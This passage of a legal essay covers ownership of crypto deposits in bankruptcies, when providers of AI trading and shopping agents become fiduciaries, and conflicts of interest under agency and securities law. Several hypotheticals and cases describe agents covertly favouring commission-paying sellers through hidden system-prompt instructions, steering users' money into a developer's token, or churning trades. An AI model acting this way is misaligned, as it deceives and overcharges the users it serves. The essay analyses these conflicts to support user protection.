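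Celsius, a US crypto lender, went bankrupt in July 2022. Its Earn program, which paid customers for depositing cryptocurrency, had about 600,000 accounts holding about $4.2 billion. In January 2023 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York held, in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Ownership of Earn Account Assets*, that the deposits belonged to Celsius. Under the terms, customers granted Celsius "all right and title" to the deposits, and Celsius could lend, sell or pledge them. Celsius also warned in the terms that customers might be unable to recover their deposits in a bankruptcy.

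Customers objected that the terms repeatedly called the deposits loans, which suggests to most people that the lender remains the owner. Chief Judge Martin Glenn answered that someone who lends money or property without security is an unsecured creditor anyway. Some customers also relied on public statements by the chief executive, but nobody submitted them as evidence. The judge allowed individual customers to argue later that they had never formed a valid contract, and he did not rule on Celsius's separate custody accounts.

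Celsius had obtained consent more carefully than Gatecoin. When it introduced the sixth version of its terms, it notified existing customers in a pop-up window and asked them to tick a box and click to agree. It suspended the accounts of those who had not agreed within two weeks. Customers with 99% of the Earn assets accepted that version or a later one. Few of them probably read the terms closely, but they had an opportunity to refuse.

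In Celsius and most of Gatecoin, the courts decided who owned the assets based on the wording of the terms. Where the terms were silent, as in Cryptopia's early years, the judge looked at whether the company used the assets as its own. If a provider promises a trust but lets its software lend out users' tokens for the company's profit, creditors would have a good argument that no trust exists, though a court could instead treat the lending as a breach of trust.

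### Security entitlements under Article 8

US law has a statutory alternative that does not require anyone to prove a trust. Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code governs securities that investors hold through a bank or broker. It can also cover other property, including crypto, if the firm and the customer agree to treat it as a "financial asset" and the firm credits it to the customer's securities account. The firm must be a securities intermediary, meaning it maintains such accounts for others as part of its regular business. An AI company could not become one merely by using the term in its contract.

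The customer then has a security entitlement, which includes a proportionate property interest in the firm's total holdings of that asset. The firm must keep enough to cover every customer, and its ordinary creditors cannot take the assets needed to do so. In the first example above, the users would again get 6,000 dollars each. Pooling causes no difficulty because the statute gives customers a share of the pool from the start. The main danger is that the firm wrongly pledges the assets for a loan, since a lender with control of them can take priority over the customers.

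It is uncertain how well this works for crypto in a bankruptcy. In July 2025, the US bankruptcy court in Delaware ruled in *In re Prime Core Technologies Inc* that the commingled crypto and cash held by a failed crypto custodian belonged to the bankruptcy estate, and that creditors could be paid in dollars (*Delaware Bankruptcy Court Rules Commingled Cryptocurrency Belongs to Debtors' Estates*).

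A later lawsuit in the same bankruptcy, against the payments company Strike, raises the Article 8 question directly. In July 2026 SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, asked to file a brief supporting Strike's motion to dismiss. SIFMA's *Prime Core Technologies, Inc* (2026) describes the issue as whether customers' crypto is estate property or counts as financial assets in a securities account because their agreements contained a standard Article 8 clause. The answer will matter to customers of other custodians that use the same clause. It would also affect the SEC's October 2026 proposal, under which clients of an adviser that holds crypto keys would have to agree to similar treatment.

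### When software keeps moving the assets

A software agent might trade for all 100 users at once, moving their tokens between wallets and exchanges every few minutes. This does not by itself prevent a trust, because Justice Gendall held that a trust can cover a pool whose contents and beneficiaries constantly change. In a 2024 Hong Kong case against JPEX, another exchange, the company had moved two customers' tokens out of their wallets within five minutes of the deposits, according to Charltons. Bernacchi Chambers' *Chan Wing Yan v JP-Ex Crypto Asset Platform Pty Ltd* explains that the judge still found all three certainties on the facts the customers alleged. However, JPEX did not defend the case.

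Who owns the assets depends more on the records than on whether the assets have been moved. Suppose the software buys $50,000 of a token for the whole group at noon, to be divided among the users at midnight, and the provider fails at 6 p.m. If a rule fixed in advance gives each user an equal share, a court can work out who owns what. If the software was going to decide at midnight who should get the tokens, no user had an identifiable share when the provider failed. A court might then find that the group owned the tokens together or that the provider owned them.

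When the software trades often, who bears a loss also depends partly on luck. If each type of coin has a separate trust, as in Cryptopia, a theft falls on the users who hold the stolen coin. Suppose the software has put 50 users into coin A and 50 into coin B, with 10,000 dollars each, and a thief takes 400,000 of the 500,000 dollars in coin A. The coin A users get back 2,000 dollars each, and the coin B users get back their full 10,000. If the software had swapped the two groups' holdings an hour before the theft, the other group would have borne the loss. Users might prefer terms that spread such losses equally, but the provider would have to write them before a loss occurred.

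If the provider has misused trust assets, users may need to trace them, which means following their value into whatever replaced them. Courts limit tracing when the money has been mixed with other money. Suppose the provider wrongly moves a user's 10,000 dollars into its own empty account, spends all but 2,000 and later deposits 50,000 of its own. The user can normally trace only 2,000 dollars into the account, because that was the lowest balance between the two deposits. To recover the rest as property, the user has to find what the provider bought with it. If software empties and refills accounts many times a day, a liquidator could have to follow thousands of small transfers. Slides for a 2026 session of the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI) describe tracing as critical once a company has commingled assets. They also describe the case law on tracing in crypto bankruptcies as still developing.

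A public blockchain makes tracing easier, but it does not show trades recorded only in a company's internal ledger. Cryptopia and Gatecoin both recorded trades between customers this way. The provider could avoid most of these problems by giving each user a separate address, though this would add transaction fees and make trading less efficient.

The Gatecoin ruling creates a further risk for people who use software agents. Customers there kept the protection of a trust only if they stayed away from the platform after its terms changed. A software agent might log in every few minutes, and if a court attributes those logins to the user, the user could accept new terms within minutes of their publication without knowing it. 10,000 dollars held on trust could then become an unsecured claim. A provider that wants users' consent to such a change should have to get it from the users themselves,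 and a careful user would forbid the software to accept new terms.

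## When a provider or developer becomes a fiduciary

US law makes someone a fiduciary in three main ways. The person may take on a role the law already treats as fiduciary, such as trustee. A statute may impose the status. Or a court may find that one person depended on another so heavily that the relationship calls for fiduciary duties. A provider that charges users for choosing their investments is very probably a fiduciary under the Investment Advisers Act. A provider whose program only shops or pays bills is much less likely to be one, and so is a developer that only supplies the model.

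### Trustees and legal agents

A trustee is a fiduciary, so a provider that holds users' tokens on trust, as Cryptopia did, owes fiduciary duties even if its terms never mention them. The extent of those duties depends on what the provider agreed to do. A provider like Celsius, which owned its customers' deposits, is not a trustee. A developer is rarely a trustee, because it normally has no title to the user's assets.

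A legal agent is also a fiduciary. A provider can still be an agent if its terms deny it, because under the Restatement of Agency the answer depends on the relationship and not on its label. A provider that offers to buy things for the user, runs the program on its own servers and takes a fee per purchase looks like a legal agent. A company that publishes open-source code for users to run at home looks more like a toolmaker. Many products on sale in 2026 fall between these two cases.

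A company's duties also depend on whom it is acting for. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a traveller who asks Alaska Airlines' own program for a flight under 300 dollars. The program helps the traveller, but the traveller is at best a third party dealing with the airline. By contrast, an author may well have an agency relationship with LitAI, the paper's imaginary literary agency, whose software pitches new authors' books to publishers. By this reasoning, a crypto exchange whose assistant sells the exchange's own tokens is a seller, like the airline, even if the assistant sounds helpful.

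### Investment advisers

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. In 1963 the Supreme Court recognised that such advisers are fiduciaries. That duty rests on the Act's antifraud section, which applies to every investment adviser, so a provider cannot escape the duty by failing to register.

A provider that charges a user 20 dollars a month for a program that picks shares in a linked brokerage account is very probably an adviser, because the subscription is compensation and choosing shares for someone counts as advising them. It would probably fall outside the Act if its program traded only bitcoin, which is not a security, or booked hotels.

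The provider might rely on the Act's exclusion for publishers of genuine financial publications "of general and regular circulation". The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe's advisory firm lost its registration after he was convicted of several offences, including misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing newsletters with stock recommendations, and the SEC sued to stop him. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe because his newsletters gave every subscriber the same advice and he had no person-to-person relationship with his readers of the kind that makes an adviser a fiduciary. The Court also noted that the newsletters were not promotional material for particular shares and did not appear only when the market moved.

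A program that reads a user's balance and buys shares for that user's account is very different from a newsletter. The harder case is a general-purpose model that a user connects to a brokerage account, as Robinhood now permits. The company that sells the model could argue that it is in the business of selling an assistant that also writes letters and code, not of giving investment advice. SEC staff guidance from 1987 weakens this argument, because it treats a firm as an adviser even if advice is not its main business. The company could not easily claim to be a publisher either, since the model writes each answer for one person and may base it on that person's holdings. Its best defence is probably that it never offered to manage anyone's investments and the user chose to use the model that way.

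Brokers are excluded from the definition of investment adviser if their advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and they receive no special compensation for it. In June 2019 the SEC said that unlimited discretion over a customer's account is not solely incidental. A broker that lets its own program trade freely would therefore probably be an adviser. A broker has a stronger case for the exclusion if its program asks the customer to approve each trade.

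The SEC published a separate interpretation that month on what advisers owe their clients, and confirmed that it applies to robo-advisers. An adviser and a client can agree to limit the relationship, for example to a single account. But the adviser cannot contract out of the duty altogether. For example, the SEC considers a statement that the adviser "will not act as a fiduciary" inconsistent with the Act. A provider that is an adviser therefore gains little from terms that make the user solely responsible for what the program does.

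### The functional test for pension plans

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA, governs most private-sector workplace pension plans in the US. It makes a person a fiduciary "to the extent" that the person performs certain functions:

- exercising discretion over how the plan is managed, or any authority or control over its assets,
- giving investment advice for a fee, or
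- having discretion over how the plan is administered.

A person's job title does not determine whether they are a fiduciary. In *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), the Supreme Court explained that a court must first ask whether the person was performing a fiduciary function when they took the action being challenged. An employer can therefore be a fiduciary when it selects investments for an employee benefit plan, but not when it decides to make the plan less generous.

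This test suits software well because it depends on what each company does. If a plan uses a program that moves its money between funds, the provider that runs the program is probably a fiduciary for those transfers. The part of the definition about assets does not mention discretion, so a provider with a capped permission to spend plan money could also qualify. A developer that trained the underlying model but has no access to the plan would not qualify. The statute protects a user's 10,000 dollars only if the money is in a workplace plan, but it has become a model for proposals with broader coverage.

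### A relationship of trust

Courts can also find a fiduciary relationship between people who fit none of the standard roles. In *EBC I v. Goldman Sachs* (2005), the online toy shop eToys alleged that the bank had advised it on the price for its initial public offering while secretly standing to gain from a low price. An underwriter does not normally owe fiduciary duties to the company selling the shares, but New York's highest court let the claim proceed because eToys had alleged that it relied on the bank for expert advice beyond what the underwriting contract required. English judges similarly ask whether someone has undertaken to act for another in circumstances that create a relationship of trust and confidence.

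The most ambitious attempt to apply this reasoning to software was an English case, *Tulip v Van der Laan and ors* (2023). Tulip Trading was a Seychelles company associated with Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who claimed to have invented bitcoin. The company said it owned about $4 billion of bitcoin at two blockchain addresses and had lost the private keys in a hack. It sued the software developers of four bitcoin networks, arguing that they owed it a fiduciary duty to write a patch to move the coins to an address it could control.

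Tulip's argument depended on how much power the developers had. Anyone could propose a change to a network's software, but only people with the password to its code database could implement one. They decided which bugs to fix and which to leave alone. The miners, who operate the computers that validate transactions, had little choice but to install updates, because otherwise they could no longer mine the network that most people used.

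The developers disputed nearly all of this. They described themselves as part of a large and changing group of contributors with no organisation. They predicted that miners would refuse to run a patch that went against bitcoin's core values, and that a disagreement might split the network in two without getting Tulip its coins.

In March 2022 Mrs Justice Falk rejected the claim before trial. She thought that even if Tulip's facts were true, coin owners could not realistically be said to have entrusted their property to a fluctuating and unidentified body of developers. The Court of Appeal disagreed in February 2023. Tulip only had to show a serious issue to be tried, meaning a real prospect of success, and courts are reluctant to settle controversial points of law on assumed facts.

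Lord Justice Birss found a realistic argument that the developers of each network were fiduciaries. On that argument, they were a sufficiently well-defined group to owe duties, they had taken on a role that involved making discretionary decisions for other people about those people's property, and the owners had entrusted that property to their care. They would have to be loyal to users rather than serve themselves, and would sometimes have to take positive action. According to the passage of the judgment quoted by White & Case, that action could "realistically" include introducing code to move an owner's bitcoin to safety.

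The court did not decide whether any of this was correct, and the claim never got to trial. In March 2024 another judge ruled that Wright had not invented bitcoin, as Rowe (2024) reported in *Jack Dorsey–backed COPA tells court that Craig Wright ‘lied on an extraordinary scale’*. In a passage of the written ruling reproduced by LWN, that judge accused Wright of deliberately producing false documents to support false claims. Tulip dropped its case against the developers on 16 April 2024, according to Law360's *Craig Wright's Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024), and no court decided whether Tulip had ever owned the coins.

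The step about entrusting seems the weakest, because most coin owners have never dealt with the developers, who may be volunteers and can stop whenever they like. Lawyers quoted by New Law Journal (2023) warned that if the claim succeeded, anyone who contributed open-source code could owe duties to all of its users and face billion-dollar claims from strangers. The remedy was also dangerous, because a developer who moves coins for someone who says they lost the key may be taking them from their real owner. The findings about Wright's documents make that concern look well founded. A developer could reasonably insist on a court order first.

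A provider has a much weaker case against owing fiduciary duties than the bitcoin developers had. It is an identifiable company, it has a contract with the user and usually charges a fee, and it can change its software without persuading any miners. If a court ever accepts Birss's reasoning for volunteer developers, it could hardly reject the same reasoning for a company that can push an update to a user's wallet app.

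### Information fiduciaries and the duty to shareholders

Before software agents were common, law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating online platforms as "information fiduciaries". Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, summarises the idea as placing platforms under constraints like those on doctors and lawyers. Platforms would have to keep users' data private and secure, and act in users' best interests.

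Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the idea in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2019. Their best-known objection is that it would divide the loyalties of a platform's directors. Most large US technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company makes its money by using people's data to sell advertising, shareholders' interests often conflict with users' interests. Khan and Pozen thought doctors were a poor comparison because a doctor does not normally earn a living by letting companies market things to patients. They also feared the proposal would make the platforms look trustworthy and distract from stronger remedies, such as antitrust law.

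Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to make the company comply, just as they must make it obey environmental law, and shareholders could not complain about the lost revenue. Andrew Tuch, another law professor, made a similar argument in 2021. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, points to healthcare and finance, where duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them.

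The replies are convincing as a matter of law. Publicly traded asset managers owe duties to their clients, and nobody thinks this puts their directors in an impossible position. But Khan and Pozen's practical concern remains. A company that earns most of its revenue from a conflict of interest has a strong incentive to interpret its duties narrowly, and legal rules that rank users above shareholders do not remove that incentive.

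How much this matters for software agents depends on who pays the provider. A provider that charges a subscription earns the same whichever fund its program picks. A provider that offers the program free and collects a 1% commission from sellers earns $100 when the program spends $10,000 of the user's money with those sellers, and nothing when it finds a better deal elsewhere. Fiduciary duties would threaten the second business much more. Some companies might have to start charging users, a disadvantage for people who prefer a free product.

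### Whether courts can act without a new statute

No US legislature has adopted the information fiduciary proposal in the form its proponents wanted. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, an April 2026 article by Marks, argues that the proposal failed because platforms lack features that fiduciary law has always required. A social network has no defined purpose that it carries out for the user. Users do not delegate anything meaningful to it, and they are not vulnerable to it in the way that a client is to a trusted adviser. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which creates the kind of relationship that social networks lacked.

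According to Marks, courts can therefore find fiduciary duties today by examining the facts, as they have long done for new kinds of relationship. They would look at how the company markets the system, how it designed the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. The third factor is new, because older tools such as typewriters could not persuade their owners to trust them. A program sold for tracking household budgets, for example, might tell a worried user to leave the savings to it, and the user might then stop checking the account. On Marks's view, the program's own words can help create a duty, which falls on the company that deployed the program.

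The duty would cover only what the system had in effect taken on. A company that offers a medical chatbot does not acquire all the obligations of a doctor, and users may reasonably expect less of it. The case for a duty is stronger when a company sells a system as a substitute for a professional than when users trust the system without being invited to. Marks also argues that companies should not be able to disclaim these duties in boilerplate terms, since it would be opportunistic to cultivate a client's trust and then deny a fiduciary's responsibility.

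Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts probably will not impose a duty of loyalty on providers or developers under common law, because agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. They want Congress to impose the duty through a statute modelled on ERISA, using agency law as a template for the duty. Under their proposal, a company would be a fiduciary only when a software agent under its control acts on a user's behalf with delegated authority, and only within the scope of that authority. Congress would start with sectors already regulated, such as finance and healthcare.

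The brief seems to overstate what agency law requires. Under the Restatement, the principal needs a right to control the agent but does not have to use it, and clients rarely supervise how a broker fills an order. A user who can set the budget, change the goal and stop the program has a fair amount of control over the task but none over how the developer trained the model. More importantly, agency is only one route to fiduciary status. Marks relies on the relationship of trust, where courts look at how much the user depends on the company, and a user with very little control is, if anything, more dependent.

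Marks is therefore probably right that courts have the power to act now, but it is less certain that they will use it. Judges are generally slow to find fiduciary duties in ordinary commercial contracts, and most users will have clicked to accept terms that describe the product as a tool. Deciding case by case also makes it hard for providers to know in advance whether they are fiduciaries. A provider of a shopping program might wait years for a ruling, because few users would pay for a test case when only 500 dollars is at stake. A statute could settle the question much sooner, but Congress has passed no general law on AI agents.

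*Agents Aren't Agents* raises a difficulty for both proposals. The company that trains a model shapes its behaviour through its weights, the host through system instructions, a third company through added prompts and tools, and the user through requests. The paper concludes that loyalty is inevitably divided among them. Identifying a single legal agent is also hard when several companies have influenced the same decision.

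A company can still be a fiduciary when it shares control with others. Several companies can be fiduciaries of one pension plan, for example, each for its own function. The provider is the natural candidate here because it deals with the user, chooses the model and decides what the program may do with the money. It should have to answer to the user for a poor choice of model, and it can bargain with the developer for compensation.

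It is harder to establish that a developer is a fiduciary than that a provider is. A developer might train its model to favour a stablecoin it issues, and a provider might use the model without knowing this. The software agent then moves a user's 10,000 dollars into that stablecoin. Genasci Smith and colleagues want developers to owe a duty of loyalty as well, which would cover this kind of steering. But they also require the software agent to be under the company's control, which might exclude a developer that only sells access to a model. To cover this developer, a legislature would need to specify that deliberately shaping a model's choices counts as control. Without such a rule, the user would probably have to rely on the law against deceptive business practices, or on a claim against the provider.

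### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft bill that Senator Mark Warner's office published for discussion in June 2026, would impose duties of this kind by statute. The bill is mainly about competition. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to give users' software agents access on the same terms as the users themselves. In return, the agents would have to meet certain standards of conduct.

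The draft calls such a program a "custodial user agent" and defines it as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform for them. The authorisation must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. Despite the name, the program does not need custody of anything. The company that operates or offers it would have to register with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the program could use a platform's interface. The FTC could let companies register by attesting to their own compliance, and would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. It could also recognise independent certification bodies, and a company they approved would be presumed compliant unless evidence showed otherwise.

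Oddly, the draft also treats users who run a program only for themselves as providers. Someone running OpenClaw on a home computer would have to register with a federal agency before using it to shop through the new interface.

Under the draft, a custodial user agent may not manage a user's purchases or financial accounts in any way that:

- "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user",
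- will result in reasonably foreseeable harm to the user, or
- is inconsistent with the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

It must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, protect the user's data, keep real-time records and get the user's specific permission before passing its authority to another company's system. No contract, terms of service or user consent can waive these duties. This rule is stricter than the Advisers Act, under which a client can consent to a particular conflict after full disclosure.

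Warner's office (2026) wrote in a summary that a program with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". The draft's list of duties does not use the word "fiduciary", so a court would have to decide how much of the case law on fiduciaries applies.

More seriously, the draft places the duties on the software, which cannot owe any. Read literally, the ban on self-dealing covers only what benefits the program, but when a program books an expensive hotel, the commission goes to the provider. Goodman reads the draft as requiring Amazon to make sure that its assistant Alexa serves the shopper and not Amazon, which is surely what Warner intends. A court could often reach that result through the other two prohibitions, since few users expect a program to overpay so that its provider can earn a commission. It would be simpler to ban whatever benefits the provider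 or its partners at the user's expense.

The draft is also unclear about how far the provider is responsible for the program's actions. It would require the provider to take "reasonable measures" to ensure compliance, and would attribute violations to the provider if they form a "pattern or practice", which one disastrous purchase would not. But another clause tells the FTC to make rules for removing a provider from the register if its software "has violated" the duties, which suggests that a single violation might be enough for removal.

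By contrast, the prohibition on foreseeable harm is too broad. Anyone who buys shares can foresee that they may fall, so a literal reading would make the provider liable for ordinary investment losses. The FTC would presumably interpret the clause in light of the prudence requirement.

The draft would not cover many software agents that handle money, because it applies only to dealings with large platforms. Personal finance companies count as platforms if they are big enough, but the draft would impose no duties on a program that trades through a broker with 20 million customers, or moves tokens from the user's own wallet, unless the program also dealt with a larger platform.

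Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor and shows its referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Judging by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's (2026) account, the introduced version imposes broadly the same duties as the draft. The firm also notes that the bill does not address when a software agent can bind its user, or who bears the loss if an agent acts without authority. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and someone would have to introduce it again.

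## Loyalty: conflicts of interest in software that spends or invests

A provider that owes a user fiduciary duties may have to give up a commission from a seller even if the user got the best deal available. This follows from two rules that English judges developed for trustees and other fiduciaries. The **no-conflict rule** forbids fiduciaries to put themselves where their own interest conflicts with their duty. The **no-profit rule** requires them to hand over any profit they make from their position. Informed consent from the person they act for is a defence to both. Lord Herschell stated the two rules in *Bray v Ford* (1896), a libel case.

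### Liability without loss

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took a new one for himself. The Lord Chancellor found no fraud, and the child arguably lost nothing, since the landlord would not have dealt with him anyway. But the Lord Chancellor said, in the passage reproduced on judy.legal, that the trustee should have let the lease run out, even if this made him "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". He worried that if trustees could take such leases for themselves, landlords would rarely renew them for beneficiaries. A trustee who hopes to get the lease has little reason to argue hard for the child. The order, also reproduced in Casemine's *Keech v. Sandford*, gave the child the new lease and the profits made since the renewal.

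The leading modern case is *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), which lawyers usually cite as *Boardman v Phipps* (1967). Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned a minority stake in a company. He and Tom Phipps, a beneficiary, thought the company was badly run. They bought a controlling stake with their own money and reorganised the business. The trust gained about £47,000 and the two men about £75,000. Another beneficiary sued for the men's profit and won. According to LawProf's *Boardman v Phipps [1967] 2 AC 46*, the two men had acted in good faith, and the trial judge let them deduct their costs and a "liberal allowance" for their work. The House of Lords upheld the decision by three to two.

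The UK Supreme Court kept the strict rule in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025). Fiduciaries who had to give up a large profit had asked for a more lenient rule, under which they could keep whatever they would have earned without a breach. Seven justices heard the appeal because adopting that rule would have meant departing from *Boardman* and an earlier House of Lords decision.

The lenient version would greatly benefit providers, because they could argue that their software would have chosen the same seller without the commission. They could even test this by running the program again with the commission removed. Nobody can run that test on a human trustee, so the option weakens one argument for strictness. But the provider controls the model and the logs, and a user who is owed 20 dollars cannot afford an expert to check the test. The strict rule still seems better for small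 purchases.

### The agency rules and informed consent

US agency law has similar rules. In the American Law Institute's Restatement, section 8.01 requires a legal agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The next four sections prohibit particular conduct:

- **Section 8.02:** gaining a material benefit from a third party through the agent's position, such as a commission from a seller.
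- **Section 8.03:** dealing with the principal as the other side of a transaction, or on its behalf. A provider that sells the user its own tokens does this.
- **Section 8.04:** competing with the principal or helping the principal's competitors.
- **Section 8.05:** using the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. A provider would breach this if it saw that 1,000 users were about to buy a token and bought some first.

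Section 8.04 creates a difficulty for a provider with a million users, because two of them may ask for the same flat. Human estate agents also serve rival buyers, but their clients generally know it. A provider should probably tell users how it decides which of them gets the flat, especially if it favours those who pay for the premium version.

Under section 8.06, the principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be a breach. For the consent to be valid, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose all material facts that it knows or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover either a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* explains that full disclosure followed by "knowing and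 uncoerced assent" in effect cleanses a disloyal act.

*Boardman* illustrates how consent can fail. Judging by the letters quoted in vLex's *Phipps v Boardman*, one of the three trustees assumed that the trust would pay for the shares. Boardman wrote back that he and Tom Phipps had made the offer personally, and she did not reply. Nobody told the third trustee anything. On this reasoning, a provider that emails users about a new commission and hears nothing back does not have their consent.

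Ticking a box is better evidence of consent than silence, but the user still has to know what the box covers. Similarly, under the SEC's 2019 interpretation of advisers' duties, an adviser that has a conflict cannot merely disclose that it "may" have one.

### A commission the user does not know about

Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The software agent finds one seller offering it for $450 and another for $425, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The user stayed within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

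Suppose the seller paid the provider 20 dollars. If the provider is the user's legal agent, the user can claim that money under section 8.02, and could do so even if both sellers had charged 425 dollars. The 25-dollar overpayment is a separate loss. These sums are too small for most people to sue over, but a provider that took such a payment a million times would have collected 20 million dollars.

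Disclosure can cure this conflict if it is specific enough. "We may earn a commission" is probably inadequate, because it does not reveal that the commission affects which offer the program picks. Consent would be clearest if the user gave it at the point of purchase, with both prices and the commission on the screen. A user who wants to delegate purchases without approving each one could agree in advance to pay up to 5% more than the lowest price found. If the lowest price were 425 dollars, the program could spend about 21 dollars more, so the 450-dollar purchase would still be a breach.

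Riedl and Desai also describe a human agent who is sent to buy 100 widgets for 10,000 dollars, finds them for 9,000, bills the principal for 10,000 and keeps the difference. A provider could lawfully make the same 1,000 dollars by acting as a shop and quoting its own price, since a shop does not normally owe its customers loyalty. It cannot promise to find the user the best deal and then keep the saving.

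### Instructions the user cannot see

The provider can put a line in the system prompt telling the model to favour certain sellers, so the commission need not appear anywhere in the user's conversation with the program. Riedl and Desai point out that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks instructions from the platform and from developers above those of the user. In one of the specification's examples, an assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers information about its own company's. That is normal for a shop's assistant, but it would be disloyal in a program that a user had hired to compare sellers.

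A hidden instruction creates a conflict of interest when it makes the program sacrifice the user's interests for someone else's. Many hidden instructions are harmless or even useful, such as an order to avoid known scam sites. A provider therefore has to disclose any instruction that favours itself or its partners, but it does not have to publish its whole system prompt. Disclosure cures the conflict only if the user can understand how the instruction changes what the program buys.

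A preference that comes from training is harder to disclose because it is not written down. In another example from Riedl and Desai, a software agent passes over the cheapest phonograph because a different seller has committed to ending animal cruelty, a value the model acquired in training. Nobody earns a commission, so section 8.02 does not apply, but the user still pays more for a cause they did not choose. A human agent who did this without asking would breach section 8.01. Not knowing about the preference is a poor excuse under section 8.06 if the provider should have known, and a few hundred test purchases could reveal a strong bias.

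### One model for the buyer and the seller

Suppose a user will pay up to 500 dollars for a used camera and the seller will accept 400. The same provider runs the software agents on both sides, so it has access to both figures. Section 8.03 forbids the provider from acting for both people unless both consent. The provider must then deal fairly and in good faith with each of them, tell each that it also acts for the other, and disclose any other facts that would reasonably affect their judgment.

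The seller's limit of 400 dollars would affect the buyer's judgment, but it is also the seller's confidential information. The Restatement lets principals indicate that they do not wish to know particular facts, so both could agree that the provider will keep their limits secret. Disclosure therefore cures the conflict, but it leaves the user with a weaker service, because the program can pass on offers but cannot advise the buyer to hold out for 400 dollars. If the provider earns a percentage of the price, it also has a reason to steer the deal towards 500 dollars.

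Running two copies of the model, each with access to only one side's information, would reduce the risk of leaks. But the provider would still be acting for both sides and need their consent.

If two unrelated providers happen to license the same model from one developer, however, each has only one principal in the deal. Sharing a model no more creates a conflict than two estate agents having taken the same course. A seller could gain an unfair advantage by practising against a copy of the buyer's model thousands of times to learn when it gives in. That risk is a reason for the buyer's provider to choose and test its model carefully, which falls under the duty of care, not the duty of loyalty.

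### Idle cash and the Schwab settlement

A provider can also profit from how it manages the user's money. If it earns 0.1% on each trade and its program trades the user's entire $10,000 balance 20 times a month, it makes about $200 a month, or nearly a quarter of the balance in a year. Disclosing the fee would make the ordinary conflict of earning money on each trade acceptable, but it would not excuse trades made only to generate fees. This practice is called churning, and it is treated as fraud under US securities law.

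A provider can also profit from cash that its program leaves uninvested. Suppose a robo-adviser keeps 1,000 of the 10,000 dollars in cash at an affiliated bank, which pays the user 1% interest and lends the money out at 4%. The bank makes 30 dollars a year. If the rest of the portfolio returns 6%, the user earns 50 dollars a year less than if the cash had been invested.

In June 2022 the SEC settled a case of this kind with three advisory subsidiaries of Charles Schwab. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients of Schwab Intelligent Portfolios that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much of their money to keep in cash, and that the robo-adviser would seek "optimal return[s]". Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would earn clients less for the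 same risk. Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid clients. It advertised the service as having no advisory or hidden fees.

The SEC's findings covered March 2015 to November 2018. The subsidiaries paid $187 million for harmed clients, made up of about $52 million in disgorgement and interest and a $135 million penalty. They neither admitted nor denied the findings. Two of them also had to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures, advertising and marketing.

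The problem was a business decision about cash, which clients could not evaluate because they did not know who profited from it or what it cost them. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that the software malfunctioned. The settlement did not ban the practice. In a later press release, Charles Schwab told prospective clients to make sure they understood the role of cash and how the company earns income from it.

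Disclosure therefore resolved most of the regulatory problem. It is less clear that disclosure should resolve all of it, because an adviser must also act in the client's best interest, and it is hard to justify a cash level that the adviser considers worse for the client in its own analysis. Schwab's best argument would be that the cash pays for a service with no advisory fee, and that a client who understands this may reasonably accept it.

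### The SEC's attempt to go beyond disclosure

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule under which brokers and advisers could not rely on disclosure for some conflicts in their software. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) would have required a firm to:

- examine each "covered technology" it used with investors for conflicts, with tests before launch, before any material change and periodically afterwards,
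- decide whether any conflict put the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests, and
- promptly eliminate such a conflict or neutralise its effect.

Firms would also have had to keep records of their tests and of every time someone altered, overrode or disabled the software.

The SEC gave several reasons for distrusting disclosure. Software interacts with investors often, uses large datasets, and can learn each investor's preferences, so an accurate disclosure might be long, technical and constantly changing. One badly designed program could also harm many more people than one dishonest broker. But the SEC noted that firms could measure the effect of a conflict with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system that differ in one respect. For example, a provider could run its shopping program with and without the commission data and see whether it bought the 450-dollar item both times.

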